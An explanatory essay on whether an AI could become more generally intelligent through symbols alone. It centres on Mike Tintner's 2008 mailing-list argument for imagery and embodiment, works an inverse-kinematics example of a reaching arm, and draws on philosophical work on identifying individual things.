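# Can an AI become more intelligent through symbols alone? The argument that general intelligence needs images and a body

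## What the argument says

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can deal with any sort of problem a person can. Researchers have disagreed since the 1940s about whether a machine would need senses and a body to achieve this. One argument for this need is that symbols, such as words, stand only for kinds of thing, while the world consists of particular things, such as this cup or that staircase. On this view, a system can represent a particular thing only through senses or a body, so more symbolic knowledge alone cannot make an AGI more intelligent.

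The closest thing to a full statement of the argument is a long message that Mike Tintner sent to the AGI mailing list in April 2008. The list was an email forum for people designing or debating artificial general intelligence (AGI), as distinct from programs for single tasks. Tintner wrote as an outsider with views on psychology and philosophy, and didn't claim to know much about software. He held that any AGI with a purely symbolic database, mined from the web or other texts, was doomed unless it could also perform what he called imaginative simulation. He meant re-enacting perception or movement internally to understand or plan something. His reasons started from everyday verbs such as "reach", each of which covers a huge range of possible movements.

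### The position under attack

The view Tintner argued against had a long history. The roboticist Rodney Brooks finds both sides of the debate in *Intelligent Machinery*, a paper Alan Turing wrote in 1948. Turing thought a machine with a body was more likely to succeed, but he recommended starting with fields that need no body: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Much of the work in AI's first decade was on games, translation and mathematics.

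In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon stated the bodiless approach as a principle, the physical symbol system hypothesis. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes it: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." Such a system, much like a digital computer, stores symbols and rearranges them by rule. Sufficiency means that a computer can become generally intelligent without any non-symbolic process from the brain or the body, and necessity means that nothing can become generally intelligent without symbols. Tintner's argument conflicts only with sufficiency, because a mind that had to combine words with pictures would still need words.

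An obvious way to build an AGI under this hypothesis is to write down what people know. In *Post-Embodied AI*, Ben Goertzel uses the phrase "knowledge encoding" for the belief that somebody could list all the common-sense facts people learn through their bodies and give the list to a machine. Goertzel was building an AGI system, Novamente, and took part in the discussion list. In a message earlier than Tintner's, he wrote that he did not see mental imagery as a critical missing link. He said Novamente translated between symbolic and non-symbolic knowledge without it, though imagery could sometimes give insights that were hard to get otherwise. Tintner's argument requires imagery to be indispensable, not just useful.

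Tintner had some encouragement from the failures of expert systems, 1980s programs that ran on rules written by human specialists. They often failed in new situations, which Mitchell attributes to common sense that the specialists relied on without noticing and so never put into the rules. Tintner could explain the failures by holding that the missing knowledge was never verbal. But the failures don't settle the matter, because a believer in knowledge encoding could also explain them by saying that the specialists had not written down enough.

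### The argument in four steps

Tintner wrote about building an AGI, whereas the argument concerns raising the intelligence of one that already exists. He also wrote mostly about movements and scenes, and the argument speaks more broadly of individual bodies. The full argument is therefore a reconstruction, and only some of it belongs to him. It has four steps:

1. A symbol stands for a general class, such as cup or reaching, and leaves open the details of any individual member.
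2. Acting intelligently in the world means dealing with individual bodies, and success depends on the details that the class leaves open.
3. Only a sensory or bodily representation can fill in those details.
4. A system becomes more generally intelligent only by getting better at dealing with individual bodies.

Therefore symbols alone cannot make a system more generally intelligent.

Step 1 is close to Tintner's own wording. He described all words as general and open-ended. He also held something like step 2, that a reader or a robot often has to settle on one fairly precise movement to get the next sentence or action right. His version of step 3 was weaker. He left open whether working out a movement by symbols is impossible or merely impractical and absurdly complicated. The difference matters because a calculation that would be absurd for a person with a pencil may be routine for a computer.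 Step 4 is an addition to what he wrote.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If some symbols do stand for individuals, as proper names and serial numbers seem to, a database can describe individuals without help from the senses. If the details of an individual make no difference to success, knowledge of the class is enough, just as a proof about all triangles does not depend on the size of any one of them. If a table of measurements can supply the details, a symbolic system can read the table. And if general intelligence can grow in other ways, such as through better planning or mathematics, a system can become more intelligent without getting better at dealing with cups and staircases.

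Step 4 also depends on what "more intelligent" means. Johnston and Williams, in *A formal framework for the symbol grounding problem*, offer a way to make this exact. They treat a problem as a statement about the world whose truth a system has to determine. A definition of intelligence, *I*, is then a collection of problem-sets, and a system *f* is intelligent under that definition if it can solve every problem in at least one of the sets:

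*f* is intelligent under *I* ⇔ there is a problem-set *ps* in *I* such that *f* solves every *p* in *ps*.

The definition requires one complete set because people can be intelligent in different ways. Johnston and Williams give the example of Albert Einstein and Elvis Presley, who both count as geniuses for quite different skills. Step 4 is now a claim about *I*. It requires that every problem-set a system has yet to master contain problems about individual bodies, and that these be the problems the system fails on. Anyone who accepts a problem-set made up entirely of pure mathematics must therefore reject step 4.

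The definition treats a problem as a statement, so a system that merely stores the right answer counts as having solved it. By that standard, an encyclopaedia would become more intelligent with each new entry. Enhancement must therefore mean a lasting gain in the range or difficulty of the problems a system can solve, not just in the facts it stores. Johnston and Williams raise a similar point when they ask whether a symbolic system could answer questions whose answers nobody has supplied in advance, such as which letter an upside-down M resembles.

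The word "alone" is also ambiguous. It may describe a system that has only symbols, or one that already has images but learns only from symbols. The four steps count against the first kind of system, but much less against the second. A cook who can see and move gets better by reading a recipe, and Tintner himself pointed to instruction manuals as proof that general words help people acquire new skills. An AGI that could already perform sensory simulation might benefit from text in the same way, and the argument would then give no reason to expect its progress to stop.

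### Three claims inside the argument

Most of the difficulty lies in step 3, because the phrase "only a sensory or bodily representation" covers three separate claims.

According to the format claim, a system can hold or use some knowledge only as images. An image here is a representation in any of the senses (sight, touch, movement) whose parts and relations mirror those of what it represents. A street map of Paris is an image of the city, unlike the word "Paris". In *Interactions Between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, Sloman (1971) connected a similar idea, "analogical representation", with the role of intuition in reasoning. Suppose two people have all the measurements they need to work out whether a sofa will go round the bend in a staircase. One calculates the answer, while the other imagines turning the sofa and notices the corner catch. The format claim would be true in this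 case if no amount of calculation could ever give the first person the answer.

According to the information claim, facts about particular things must first come from contact with those things, but can then be passed on in any format. For example, you can't learn from an encyclopaedia that the milk at home has run out. Someone has to open the fridge, but they can then report it in a text message.

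The action claim is that some abilities come only from acting and observing the results. For example, nobody learns to swim just by watching swimmers, however clearly they can see them.

Any of the three claims can be true while the others are false, and factory robots illustrate the difference. An industrial robot has a body, takes readings from particular objects and moves them about. Yet Johnston and Williams place the internal representations of such robots in the most strictly symbolic of their six classes of system, because every variable in the control program has one fixed meaning, such as the position of a joint or the current reading of a distance sensor. Such a robot therefore satisfies step 3 if that step rests on the information claim or the action claim, but not if it rests on the format claim.

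Todor Arnaudov, a later contributor to the list, similarly argued in *Embodiment is just coordinate spaces, interactivity and modalities* (2011) that embodiment is not mysterious. A body gives a mind fixed coordinate spaces in which to locate its inputs, a loop between input and output, and several kinds of low-level input that the mind can relate to one another. These inputs have no meaning at first but acquire it through their relation to a basic reward system that keeps the body from destroying itself. The coordinate spaces bear on format, the low-level inputs on information, and the loop on action. A good simulated world could supply most of these components, so on Arnaudov's account embodiment does not necessarily require a robot.

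Tintner relied mainly on the format claim, and other members of the list pressed him on it. In *Why Symbolic Representation P.S.* (2008), an exchange of 24 April, Mark Waser granted that Tintner's references supported a need for grounding, meaning some connection between a system's representations and what they are about, and that images were one way to provide it. But he could not find any reference showing that images were required, "as opposed to some other form of sense or model". Tintner had answered an earlier version of this objection with a passage from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. In Barsalou's theory of grounded cognition, the brain records the experience of easing into a chair, including how the chair looks and feels and how comfortable it is, and re-enacts some of that experience whenever a person thinks about chairs.

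The passage supports Tintner's argument less than he supposed. Barsalou thinks the brain is unlikely to contain symbols that belong to no particular sense ("amodal" symbols), but he adds that if it does, they work together with sensory representations. His theory is about human brains, so it leaves open whether a machine could do the same work by other means. Defining "image" broadly enough to include touch and movement answers Waser's point about other senses, but not his point about other models.

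### Five degrees of isolation

The phrase "symbols alone" also suggests a system isolated from the world, and isolation comes in degrees. Each row of the table also allows everything the rows above it allow.

| Degree | What reaches the system | Claims that still count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No new input | Nothing; it works over what it already holds | Information and action; also format, if it holds no images |
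| Text only | Whatever people write down | Format and action |
| Recorded images | Photographs, video, sound recordings | Action |
| Interaction with software | The results of its own commands to programs, games or simulators | Action, for physical skills |
| A physical body | Sensations, and the results of its own movements | None |

The three claims require different things of a system. The information claim alone allows a system to learn only from text, provided that people keep observing the world and writing to it. The format claim alone requires only that the system have images, which it can receive or, if it is able, make from text. The action claim is the most demanding, but a system can still become a better programmer by acting and observing the results entirely within a computer. An example of a system that improved in isolation therefore proves little until it is clear how isolated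 the system was.

The table ranks what can reach a system, not how well the system uses it. *Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that a program which cannot move through physical space might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks. A system may also learn at one degree and work at another. The essay *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI* distinguishes three routes to AGI: (1) training on the language and pictures of the internet, (2) training on language and pictures followed by physical tasks, and (3) training that includes control of a body from the start. A machine on the second route would learn from recordings and then have to act in a world that responds to its actions. The essay denies that a purely digital system would count as an AGI, which places its threshold for AGI below recorded images in the table.

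### How Tintner's complaint differs from Harnad's

Readers of the list tended to think Tintner was restating a better-known objection to symbolic AI, the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Harnad asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself instead of depending on the people who read its output. Johnston and Williams illustrate the question with a database about terrorist threats. A human reader knows what the symbol "nuclear_weapon" refers to, but to a purely symbolic program it means no more than "waffle_blah". Harnad compared a symbolic program's situation to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more words that need definitions, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to.

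Harnad defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens that explicit rules combine purely by their shape, and he required that an observer be able to assign a meaning systematically to every part of the system. Johnston and Williams observe that any general-purpose programming language meets the conditions on tokens and rules. The last condition usually excludes neural networks, because nobody can pair each unit inside the network with something in the world, so Harnad's objection does not apply to them directly. A network trained only on text is therefore not necessarily a symbol system in his sense, since text is its input and the format claim concerns what the system holds inside.

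Tintner denied that his problem was the same as Harnad's. In the exchange with Waser, he insisted that he did "not mean grounding as in pointing to things" and that his subject was simulation, most of it unconscious. Harnad asks how a symbol comes to be about anything, while Tintner asks what a system must do to get from a general symbol it already has to a particular case.

Answering one of these questions may not answer the other. A program might simulate moving bodies well enough to work out particular movements, even if the simulated shapes meant something only to the engineers watching the screen. Harnad could still ask what made them movements of anything. A camera and a recognition program might connect the word "cup" with cups reliably enough to satisfy Harnad, but the system would still have to work out how to pick up a particular cup at the back of a shelf with its handle turned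 to the wall.

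## The word "reach": can symbols fix one particular movement?

Tintner built his case on verbs of movement because they are concrete enough to test. Children learn hundreds of them early, such as "push", "grab", "climb" and "reach". They also learn prepositions that give a movement its direction, like "into" and "under". Instruction manuals rely heavily on these ordinary words to teach new activities, so Tintner concluded that any AGI must have this vocabulary.

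Each of these words covers a vast range of movements. An arm can reach in any direction, straight or bent, along a direct or curved path, and people keep inventing new ways to do it. Sometimes the range doesn't matter, as in "He likes to kick things", but a reader or a robot often has to settle on one movement. Two of Tintner's examples were a man reaching for a light bulb, where the arm goes up, and a man reaching for his shoelace, where it goes down. Tintner thought the choice had to be fairly precise, because the next sentence might mention an object in the way, and a reader with no idea of the angle would not understand why the man failed.

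He considered two ways for a symbolic system to make the choice. It could list every angle at which an arm can reach, together with the usual heights of the things people reach for, or it could apply a mathematical formula. He called both absurd and almost certainly impossible. Simulation, by contrast, seemed easy to him. A person mentally draws a line from the hand to the bulb, or shapes the hand in advance to fit an object. As evidence, he noted that people struggle to explain in words how they ride a bicycle. He thought the same argument applied to all language, including words for conversations and emotions, although he accepted that he had yet to show this for abstract subjects.

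Tintner was right about lists, because they quickly become too long. A list that records the angle of each joint in a two-joint arm to the nearest degree needs 360 × 360 = 129,600 entries. A computer can easily store that many, but with seven joints, a common simplification of the human arm, the list needs about 8 × 10¹⁷. A formula avoids this problem because it doesn't need a separate label for each movement.

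### Two joints and a target

In robotics, inverse kinematics means working out which joint angles will bring a hand to a given place. The simplest useful example is an arm that moves in a vertical plane and has only a shoulder and an elbow. The upper arm is L₁ = 0.30 m long and the forearm is L₂ = 0.25 m long. The shoulder is at the origin, and the target is a light bulb x = 0.40 m in front of it and y = 0.20 m above it.

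The unknowns are two angles. The shoulder angle θ₁ is how far the upper arm is raised above the horizontal. The elbow angle θ₂ is how far the forearm turns away from the line of the upper arm, so a straight arm has θ₂ = 0.

First, find the distance r from the shoulder to the target:

r² = x² + y² = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, so r ≈ 0.447 m.

Selig (1992) explains in *Introductory Robotics* that two circles around the shoulder mark the limits of such an arm's reach. Here the outer circle has a radius of 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 m, with the arm at full stretch, and the inner circle has a radius of 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 m, with the forearm folded back.

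Next, find the elbow angle. The shoulder, elbow and hand form a triangle, and the law of cosines relates its sides:

r² = L₁² + L₂² + 2L₁L₂ cos θ₂

cos θ₂ = (0.20 − 0.09 − 0.0625) / (2 × 0.30 × 0.25) = 0.0475 / 0.15 ≈ 0.317

An angle and its negative have the same cosine, so θ₂ is either about 71.5° or about −71.5°.

The shoulder angle requires a function called atan2, which, as Northwestern University's *Inverse Kinematics of Open Chains* explains, takes the coordinates of a point and returns the direction of that point from the origin. The target lies in the direction atan2(0.20, 0.40) ≈ 26.57°. But the bend in the elbow carries the hand away from the line of the upper arm, and the shoulder must compensate:

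θ₁ = atan2(y, x) − atan2(L₂ sin θ₂, L₁ + L₂ cos θ₂)

For θ₂ ≈ 71.5°, the second term is about 32.02°, so θ₁ ≈ 26.57° − 32.02° ≈ −5.5°. For θ₂ ≈ −71.5°, the second term changes sign, so θ₁ ≈ 26.57° + 32.02° ≈ 58.6°.

Adding up the two parts of the arm confirms the first answer. The upper arm puts the elbow at about (0.299, −0.029), and the forearm adds about (0.101, 0.229), so the hand ends up at (0.40, 0.20). In course notes from Columbia University, the same method also gives two elbow angles, 45° and −45°, for an arm with two links of length 1.

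The same two equations work for any target within reach, as the following table shows for the solution with a positive elbow angle.

| Target | In front of shoulder | Above shoulder | Elbow angle | Shoulder angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bulb in the calculation | 0.40 m | 0.20 m | 71.5° | −5.5° |
| A bulb almost overhead | 0.10 m | 0.50 m | 44.2° | 58.7° |
| A shoelace, with the foot up on a bench | 0.15 m | −0.45 m | 61.1° | −99.0° |

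The equations are as general as the word "reach", since their letters stand for any target and any pair of arm lengths. They become particular once somebody replaces the letters with numbers. Tintner dismissed both formulas and lists, but the difficulty of labelling every possible movement is an argument only against lists.

The equations still leave two postures for each target, which Selig calls "elbow up" and "elbow down". In the first row of the table the elbow is 3 cm below shoulder level, but in the other posture it is about 26 cm above. The bulb's position doesn't determine which posture to use, so the system needs another criterion. If the arm starts by hanging straight down, the two joints must turn a total of about 156° to reach the elbow-down posture and about 220° to reach the elbow-up posture, so a rule that minimises turning selects elbow down. A person facing the bulb would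 also use elbow down, because a human elbow bends only one way. But a shelf at shoulder height could block the lower elbow, and the system would then have to use elbow up. A programmer can write any of these criteria as a rule, but somebody has to decide which matters most.

More joints make the choice harder. *Inverse Kinematics of Selected Mechanisms*, a textbook chapter on LibreTexts, describes a six-joint arm that can reach some points in up to 16 ways. According to the University of Illinois' *Inverse Kinematics*, there is no general formula that gives the answer directly, and a target may have no solution, several or infinitely many. Engineers can instead use a numerical method, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Such a method works for any arrangement of joints but finds only one of the possible solutions, according to the Northwestern page. Like the two equations,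 it consists of arithmetic on numbers.

### What the formula leaves out

The equations give the arm's posture at the end of a reach, but not the path the arm takes to get there. The simplest plan is to turn both joints at a steady speed. If the arm starts out hanging straight down, the hand would be about 45 cm in front of the shoulder and 27 cm below it halfway through the movement. If the person is sitting at a table, the tabletop might be there, and the hand would hit it from underneath. A program can avoid this by checking each point on the path against the positions of nearby objects, but then it needs those positions as well.

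A bigger omission from the calculation is the hand. Tintner also used the verb "handle", and his list of things to handle included a pin, an orange, a knife, soil and mud. A pin and an orange require different arrangements of the fingers, and each finger has several joints. The hand must also press hard enough to hold the object without damaging it. Mud changes shape as the fingers close on it, so measurements taken before the grasp soon become useless. Tintner could fairly reply that a two-joint arm in empty space is an easy case. The calculation refutes his claim that a formula for working out movements would be absurd in general, but it doesn't prove that anyone could write one for mud. Robots often learn difficult movements from practice instead.

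He could also ask where the numbers came from. Neither the word "bulb" nor an encyclopaedia entry on lighting contains the coordinates (0.40, 0.20). An entry might give the usual height of a ceiling, but if that height is off by 10 cm, the hand will be too. Something has to measure where this bulb is, or a person has to do it and type in the result.

When members of the list argued about this point in January 2013, Logan Streondj wrote that a robot has to measure the distance to a wall to avoid walking into it. Tintner answered that the programmer had done the measuring, not the robot, and that a person walking down an unfamiliar street doesn't measure the distance to the end before setting off. His complaint is reasonable for a robot that follows a route somebody has plotted for it, but it doesn't apply to a robot with a range finder, which can take new measurements at every step.

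So the information claim holds in this case, because facts about the particular bulb must come from some contact with it. But those facts enter the equations only as two numbers, and the equations work equally well whether a camera or a person supplies them. This case does not support the action claim, as long as somebody has already measured the arm. A robot that did not know the lengths of its limbs might have to move them to find out.

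In another message that month, Tintner offered a different defence, that mathematics and logic are based on images once you count the human who uses them as part of the system. The calculation above does depend on a triangle, and most people would draw it before writing the law of cosines. But a computer can run the finished equations without a picture of it. At most, the defence shows that people needed an image to discover the method.

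Unlike robots, readers rarely get coordinates. Somebody who pictures a man reaching for a light bulb has to guess its height, because nothing in the sentence indicates whether it is 20 cm or 40 cm above his shoulder. For most stories, it is enough to know that bulbs tend to be overhead and shoelaces near the floor. Tintner asked only for "the rough angle of reaching", and a system could store facts this coarse in words.

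### Replies on the mailing list

The arm illustrates Mark Waser's objection that grounding does not require images. If a range finder supplies the coordinates, sensors and motors connect the numbers to a real bulb and a real hand without any images. Waser also complained that Tintner credited Barsalou with a claim Barsalou had never made.

Stephen Reed also used Barsalou against Tintner, though more gently. Reed was developing an AI system called Texai, whose knowledge base was purely symbolic. In April 2008 Tintner posted a link to a paper by Barsalou on how the brain represents concepts, and Reed found one passage comforting. Barsalou wrote that the brain is a symbolic system, even if its symbols are not separate from the senses. It uses categories to interpret what it perceives, and it "does not achieve its powerful forms of intelligence by processing holistic images". For example, a photograph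 of a room may record the bulb, the shelf and the table in detail, but a robot still has to recognise which part is the bulb before it can reach for it. Reed still expected that a future Texai that saw a dog would need visual representations of dogs readily available.

Another of Tintner's correspondents, the patent lawyer Edward Porter, had raised doubts in October 2007 about how much people rely on images when they read. His example was a sentence about an Illinois corporation that services photocopiers. He said that nothing like a concrete picture came to him until he got to the word "photocopiers". Tintner replied that grounding is largely unconscious, so conscious thoughts are a misleading guide to it. But if people can't observe how they understand a sentence, then Tintner's own evidence, the feeling of mentally drawing a line to a light bulb, is not good evidence either.

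A year before Tintner's long message, Ben Goertzel had described a system close to what Tintner wanted. In March 2007 he was answering John Scanlon, a list member who thought AI lacked something between low-level learning and language. Scanlon's example was a United Nations interpreter, who in his view translates Chinese into English by way of a mental model of a moving, three-dimensional world. Goertzel replied that the design of Novamente included an "internal simulation world", a private three-dimensional space with a simple physics engine (software that calculates how objects move and collide). It would let Novamente try out actions before performing them and draw abstract sketches of things that don't exist. His team had not yet built it because they had too few people.

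Goertzel called this approach very unlike the human brain. Another member wondered why, since discoveries such as mirror neurons (brain cells that respond both to performing an action and to seeing it) suggested to him that the brain has its own simulation world. Either way, a physics engine is a poor example for the format claim, because it stores the positions of objects as numbers and applies equations to them. A simulated reach in Novamente would have involved the same sort of arithmetic as the two-joint calculation. Goertzel made a similar point to Tintner in 2013, writing that any program controlling a robot embodies some mathematical or logical formula.

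Arnaudov defended sensorimotor input on different grounds in a September 2011 message to the list. He argued that it is more general than purely symbolic input because it consists of raw numbers in a coordinate system and carries as little built-in meaning as possible. A system that starts from the finest available detail can gradually discard some of it and return to it when needed. If the system starts from a word such as "house", most of the detail is already gone. He qualified this in a 2018 note, saying that the details left at a high level are the most relevant and that a system can easily search all of them.

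Arnaudov used "house" to show how words trace back to the senses. A house has a door, a door may be made of wood, wood is a material, and a material has a surface. Water spilled on a surface may form a pool, and a finger that touches the edge of the pool gets wet. "Wet" then reduces to records of the finger's temperature dropping and of the finger sliding faster under the same force than it did when dry. Arnaudov thought an infant AGI would not need this definition, because it could touch the water, keep the record, generalise from it and only later attach the word "wet".

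Arnaudov's argument supports Tintner on the need for input from particular things, but it gives little support to the claim about format, because the arm equations take raw numbers in a coordinate system as their input. Arnaudov also expected sensorimotor processing to arrive at symbols after enough stages of generalisation, and he noted that a computer has to express all of its processing in code.

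### Equal information, unequal effort

Coordinates are hard to classify as either symbols or images. The digits "0.40" don't look like a distance, but a set of coordinates preserves the distances and directions between the things it describes. Work by Herbert Simon, co-author of the physical symbol system hypothesis, offers a way to ask about the format claim without first settling this. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, define two kinds of equivalence:

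- Two representations are informationally equivalent if everything that can be inferred from one can also be inferred from the other.
- They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from what one of them states explicitly is also quick and easy from what the other states explicitly.

Simon had already illustrated this distinction in 1978, in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, with a rectangle ABCD whose side AB is twice as long as BC. E and F are the midpoints of AB and CD, and the question is whether the lines EF and AC cross inside the rectangle. Somebody with a drawing can see at once that they do, while somebody with only the verbal description would have to prove it from the axioms of geometry. A third option is to use coordinates. If D is at (0, 0) and B at (2, 1), then EF is the line x = 1, AC is the line y = 1 − x/2, and they cross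 at (1, 0.5). All three methods use the same information, but for most people the proof is the hardest and the drawing the easiest.

Larkin and Simon measured the difference on a physics problem with three pulleys, several ropes and two weights. The task is to find how heavy the second weight must be, relative to the first, for everything to balance. They wrote the problem first as a list of statements, such as which rope runs over which pulley, and then as a diagram in which each item had a location. With both versions, the solution used the same laws of physics and took seven steps to show that the second weight is five times as heavy. With the list, a simple search procedure had to examine 138 items, because the facts for a single step were often far apart. The diagram required hardly any search, because the facts for each step were at the same location or a neighbouring one.

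They concluded that the advantages of diagrams are computational, and that a good diagram is better even when it contains no more information. This gives some support to Tintner, who had called it "utterly impractical" to work out a movement with symbols. The pulley problem shows that the choice of representation can greatly change the amount of work. People also draw many inferences from a diagram with almost no effort, because their visual system makes them automatically. When somebody draws the two diagonals of a rectangle, the point where they cross appears on the paper without any calculation.

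But the format claim needs more than this. If it means that a system can *hold* some knowledge only as images, then images and symbols can't be informationally equivalent, and some image must contain information missing from every symbolic description. Neither the arm nor the pulleys is an example. If it means that a system can *use* some knowledge only as images, then the symbolic method must be too slow for any realistic machine to finish the task in time, not merely slower. A search through 138 items is tiresome for a person, but a computer can do it almost instantly.

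Larkin and Simon's programs stored both the list and the diagram as symbols, and the "diagram" was a set of symbolic expressions that the program could look up by location. If this counts as an image, a purely symbolic computer can have images, and the format claim no longer rules out an AGI that runs on symbols. If only something like a picture counts, the two-joint arm shows that a system can choose a particular reach without one. Tintner also compared images with rather limited symbolic systems. He thought it absurd to hold a model of a room, with the usual positions of its tables and chairs, in symbolic form. *Informational equivalence but computational differences?* (Waszek, 2023) describes how Simon would do it, using a network whose nodes are objects and whose links are relations, such as the vase being on the table.

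Simon found one possible exception. When people imagine the divided rectangle from a verbal description, they seem to notice the crossing point without working it out. He thought this was hard to explain with nodes and links alone, and suggested that people might have a kind of "mind's eye". But he compared its abilities to those of coordinate geometry or a fine grid, both of which a computer can use. An image can also leave the particular case unsettled. Simon discussed the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube in which either of two faces can appear to be at the front. The drawing fits both interpretations, just as the light bulb's position fits both arm postures.

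Larkin and Simon studied diagrams on paper and only speculated that mental images work in a similar way. Waszek sees a more basic limit, which is that Simon's approach compares representations only together with a particular way of using each. A drawing of the pulleys is little help to a student who hasn't learned to draw conclusions from it, and a table of coordinates that a person uses slowly is fast for a machine that can do millions of calculations a second. Tintner's evidence about what people find easy therefore cannot establish the format claim for machines. To do that, he would have to name a task and show that every practical way of doing it with symbols fails.

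## Identical spheres and identical twins: what picks out an individual?

In the arm calculation, two numbers were enough to represent one particular light bulb. Steps 1 and 3 of the argument imply that this should be impossible, because symbols can pick out only classes, and picking out an individual requires the senses or a body. This idea is much older than AI, and philosophers have defended it better than Tintner did.

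### The case for the senses

Immanuel Kant drew a similar line in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). A concept represents things through features that many of them can share, while an intuition, which people get only through the senses, relates directly to a single thing. In one of his examples, two water drops match in every internal respect but are still two drops because they are in different places at the same time. Kant thought that people know about places through intuition, not through concepts. An intuition is singular because a thing is present to the senses, not because something resembles that thing, as a picture would.

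The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson turned this into an argument about language in *Individuals* (1959). Suppose somebody tries to identify a cup by describing it: blue, chipped at the rim, next to a bread bin in a kitchen with a green door. Each extra detail makes it less likely that another cup fits, but no amount of detail rules it out. Some distant part of the universe could contain an exact duplicate of the kitchen and everything around it, a possibility Strawson called massive reduplication. The description may fit only one cup, but its general terms can't guarantee that. Strawson's solution was to start from things the speaker can point to. Somebody who can see the kitchen can say "that cup", and can then identify things out of sight by their relation to the speaker's own position.

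*The Identity of Indiscernibles* (Black, 1952) is a dialogue in which one speaker, B, imagines a universe containing only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile across and exactly alike. The other speaker, A, says "Consider one of the spheres, *a*", and B asks which one. A thinks the question is silly, since nobody who is told to take any book off a shelf asks which book. B replies that he knows how to take a book off a shelf but has no way to select one of the spheres. He compares selecting a sphere to naming a spider in his garden, which he could do by first catching one or describing one uniquely, but not "by just thinking".

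A then tries to tell the spheres apart by their places. B replies that the only reason to call the places different is that different things occupy them. Distance doesn't help either, because each sphere is equally far from the other. A visitor to this universe could name the spheres Castor and Pollux, but the visitor would be a third thing in it, with one sphere on its left and one on its right.

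B allows the universe any amount of detail, as long as everything that happens has a duplicate at the same distance on the opposite side of a central point. The Battle of Waterloo could take place there twice, with two Napoleons. B first suggested a mirror image, but A noticed that the two Napoleons would then differ, because one would have his heart on the wrong side. Even a complete history of that universe, written in general terms, would not pick out one Napoleon rather than the other.

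Black was arguing against the principle that two things can't have all their properties in common, and philosophers still disagree about whether he refuted it. In *Back to Black*, Calosi and Varzi's sequel to the dialogue, A replies that there is only one sphere, which is in two places at once. B objects that A can't distinguish this from a universe with a single sphere in a single place. But even if Black failed to refute the principle, his dialogue clearly illustrates Strawson's point that nobody can single out one of two exact duplicates by describing it in general terms.

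It is less clear that the dialogue favours images. A drawing of Black's universe has a left sphere and a right sphere, but only because the paper has a left and a right. If you turn the paper upside down, you get the same drawing with the spheres swapped. The visitor's location in that universe, rather than a better picture of it, makes it possible to name the spheres.

### Why "I" and "this" resist replacement

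The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), he asked what he had come to believe at that moment. An indexical is a word such as "I", "now" or "this", whose reference depends on who uses it, when and where. Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped following the trail only when he believed "I am making a mess".

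No description seems able to replace the "I". If Perry had come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, he would have had no reason to look in his own cart unless he also believed that he was John Perry. A description such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi" would not have helped either. He would still have needed to believe that he was that philosopher, and he might have been wrong about the beard or the store.

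Perry found the same gap with times and places. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon stays in his office at noon, and gets up only when he realises that it starts now. Two lost campers can agree with every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about where they are.

Not everyone accepts this. *The Inessential Indexical*, a 2013 book by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, dismissed the whole topic as an illusion. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes that passage, then sides with Perry. One reason for doubt is that the same gap can arise without any indexicals. Someone who is looking for Superman and hears that Clark Kent is in the next room won't go there unless they know that Kent is Superman. But even if they know that, they won't go unless they also know which room is next to theirs. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still held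 that there are.

Perry's examples count against general descriptions, but they don't count in favour of images. In his third example, a man who wrote a hiking guide is lost beside a lake. He has a clear view of the water, the trail and the mountain, but as far as he can tell, it could be the view from any of three lakes. Perry also imagined seeing himself in a supermarket mirror and taking the reflection for somebody else. An image of himself trailing sugar would have left him just as confused as the description did.

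Besides, "I", "now" and "this" are words. A phone that shows its owner's position as a dot on a map solves the hiker's problem with a pair of numbers calculated from satellite signals.

### Serial numbers, twins and an ant

Step 1 is therefore false if it covers every symbol. "Paris" stands for one city, and a serial number stands for one drill. Suppose a factory makes ten thousand drills of the same model, and the police recover one from a thief. The owner's photograph of the drill fits all ten thousand, so the image doesn't identify it, but the serial number stamped on the casing does.

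A defender of step 1 could reply that the digits don't pick out a drill by themselves. They do so only because somebody at the factory stamped them on it, and another manufacturer may have used the same digits. Coordinates also depend on something outside the numbers. The bulb in the arm calculation was at (0.40, 0.20) relative to one particular shoulder, and a longitude is an angle from a line through Greenwich. Strawson would have expected this, since somebody has to fix the starting point by being near it. So names and numbers can stand for individuals, but not by describing them.

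Images have the same limitation. Suppose Anna and Beth are identical twins, and a photographer takes a passport picture of each in the same light and pose. Anna's picture looks just as much like Beth. It is a picture of Anna because she was sitting in front of the camera, and nobody could tell that from the picture alone.

In *Brains in a vat*, Hilary Putnam imagines an ant crawling across sand and by chance leaving a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has no intention of drawing him. Most people would say that it has not depicted Churchill, however good the likeness. Putnam thought the same would be true if the line happened to spell out Churchill's name, because neither resemblance nor spelling can make a mark represent someone it has no connection with.

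Digital images make it even harder to keep the two formats apart, because a computer stores a picture as a string of ones and zeros, just as it stores text. A greyscale picture 100 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, with 8 bits for the brightness of each pixel, takes 100 × 100 × 8 = 80,000 bits. The same amount of memory holds 10,000 characters of plain text, or about 1,700 English words.

Tintner could object that the string becomes an image only when a program treats it as a grid, with each brightness value next to its neighbours. But that program also consists of symbols, as Larkin and Simon's pulley diagram did.

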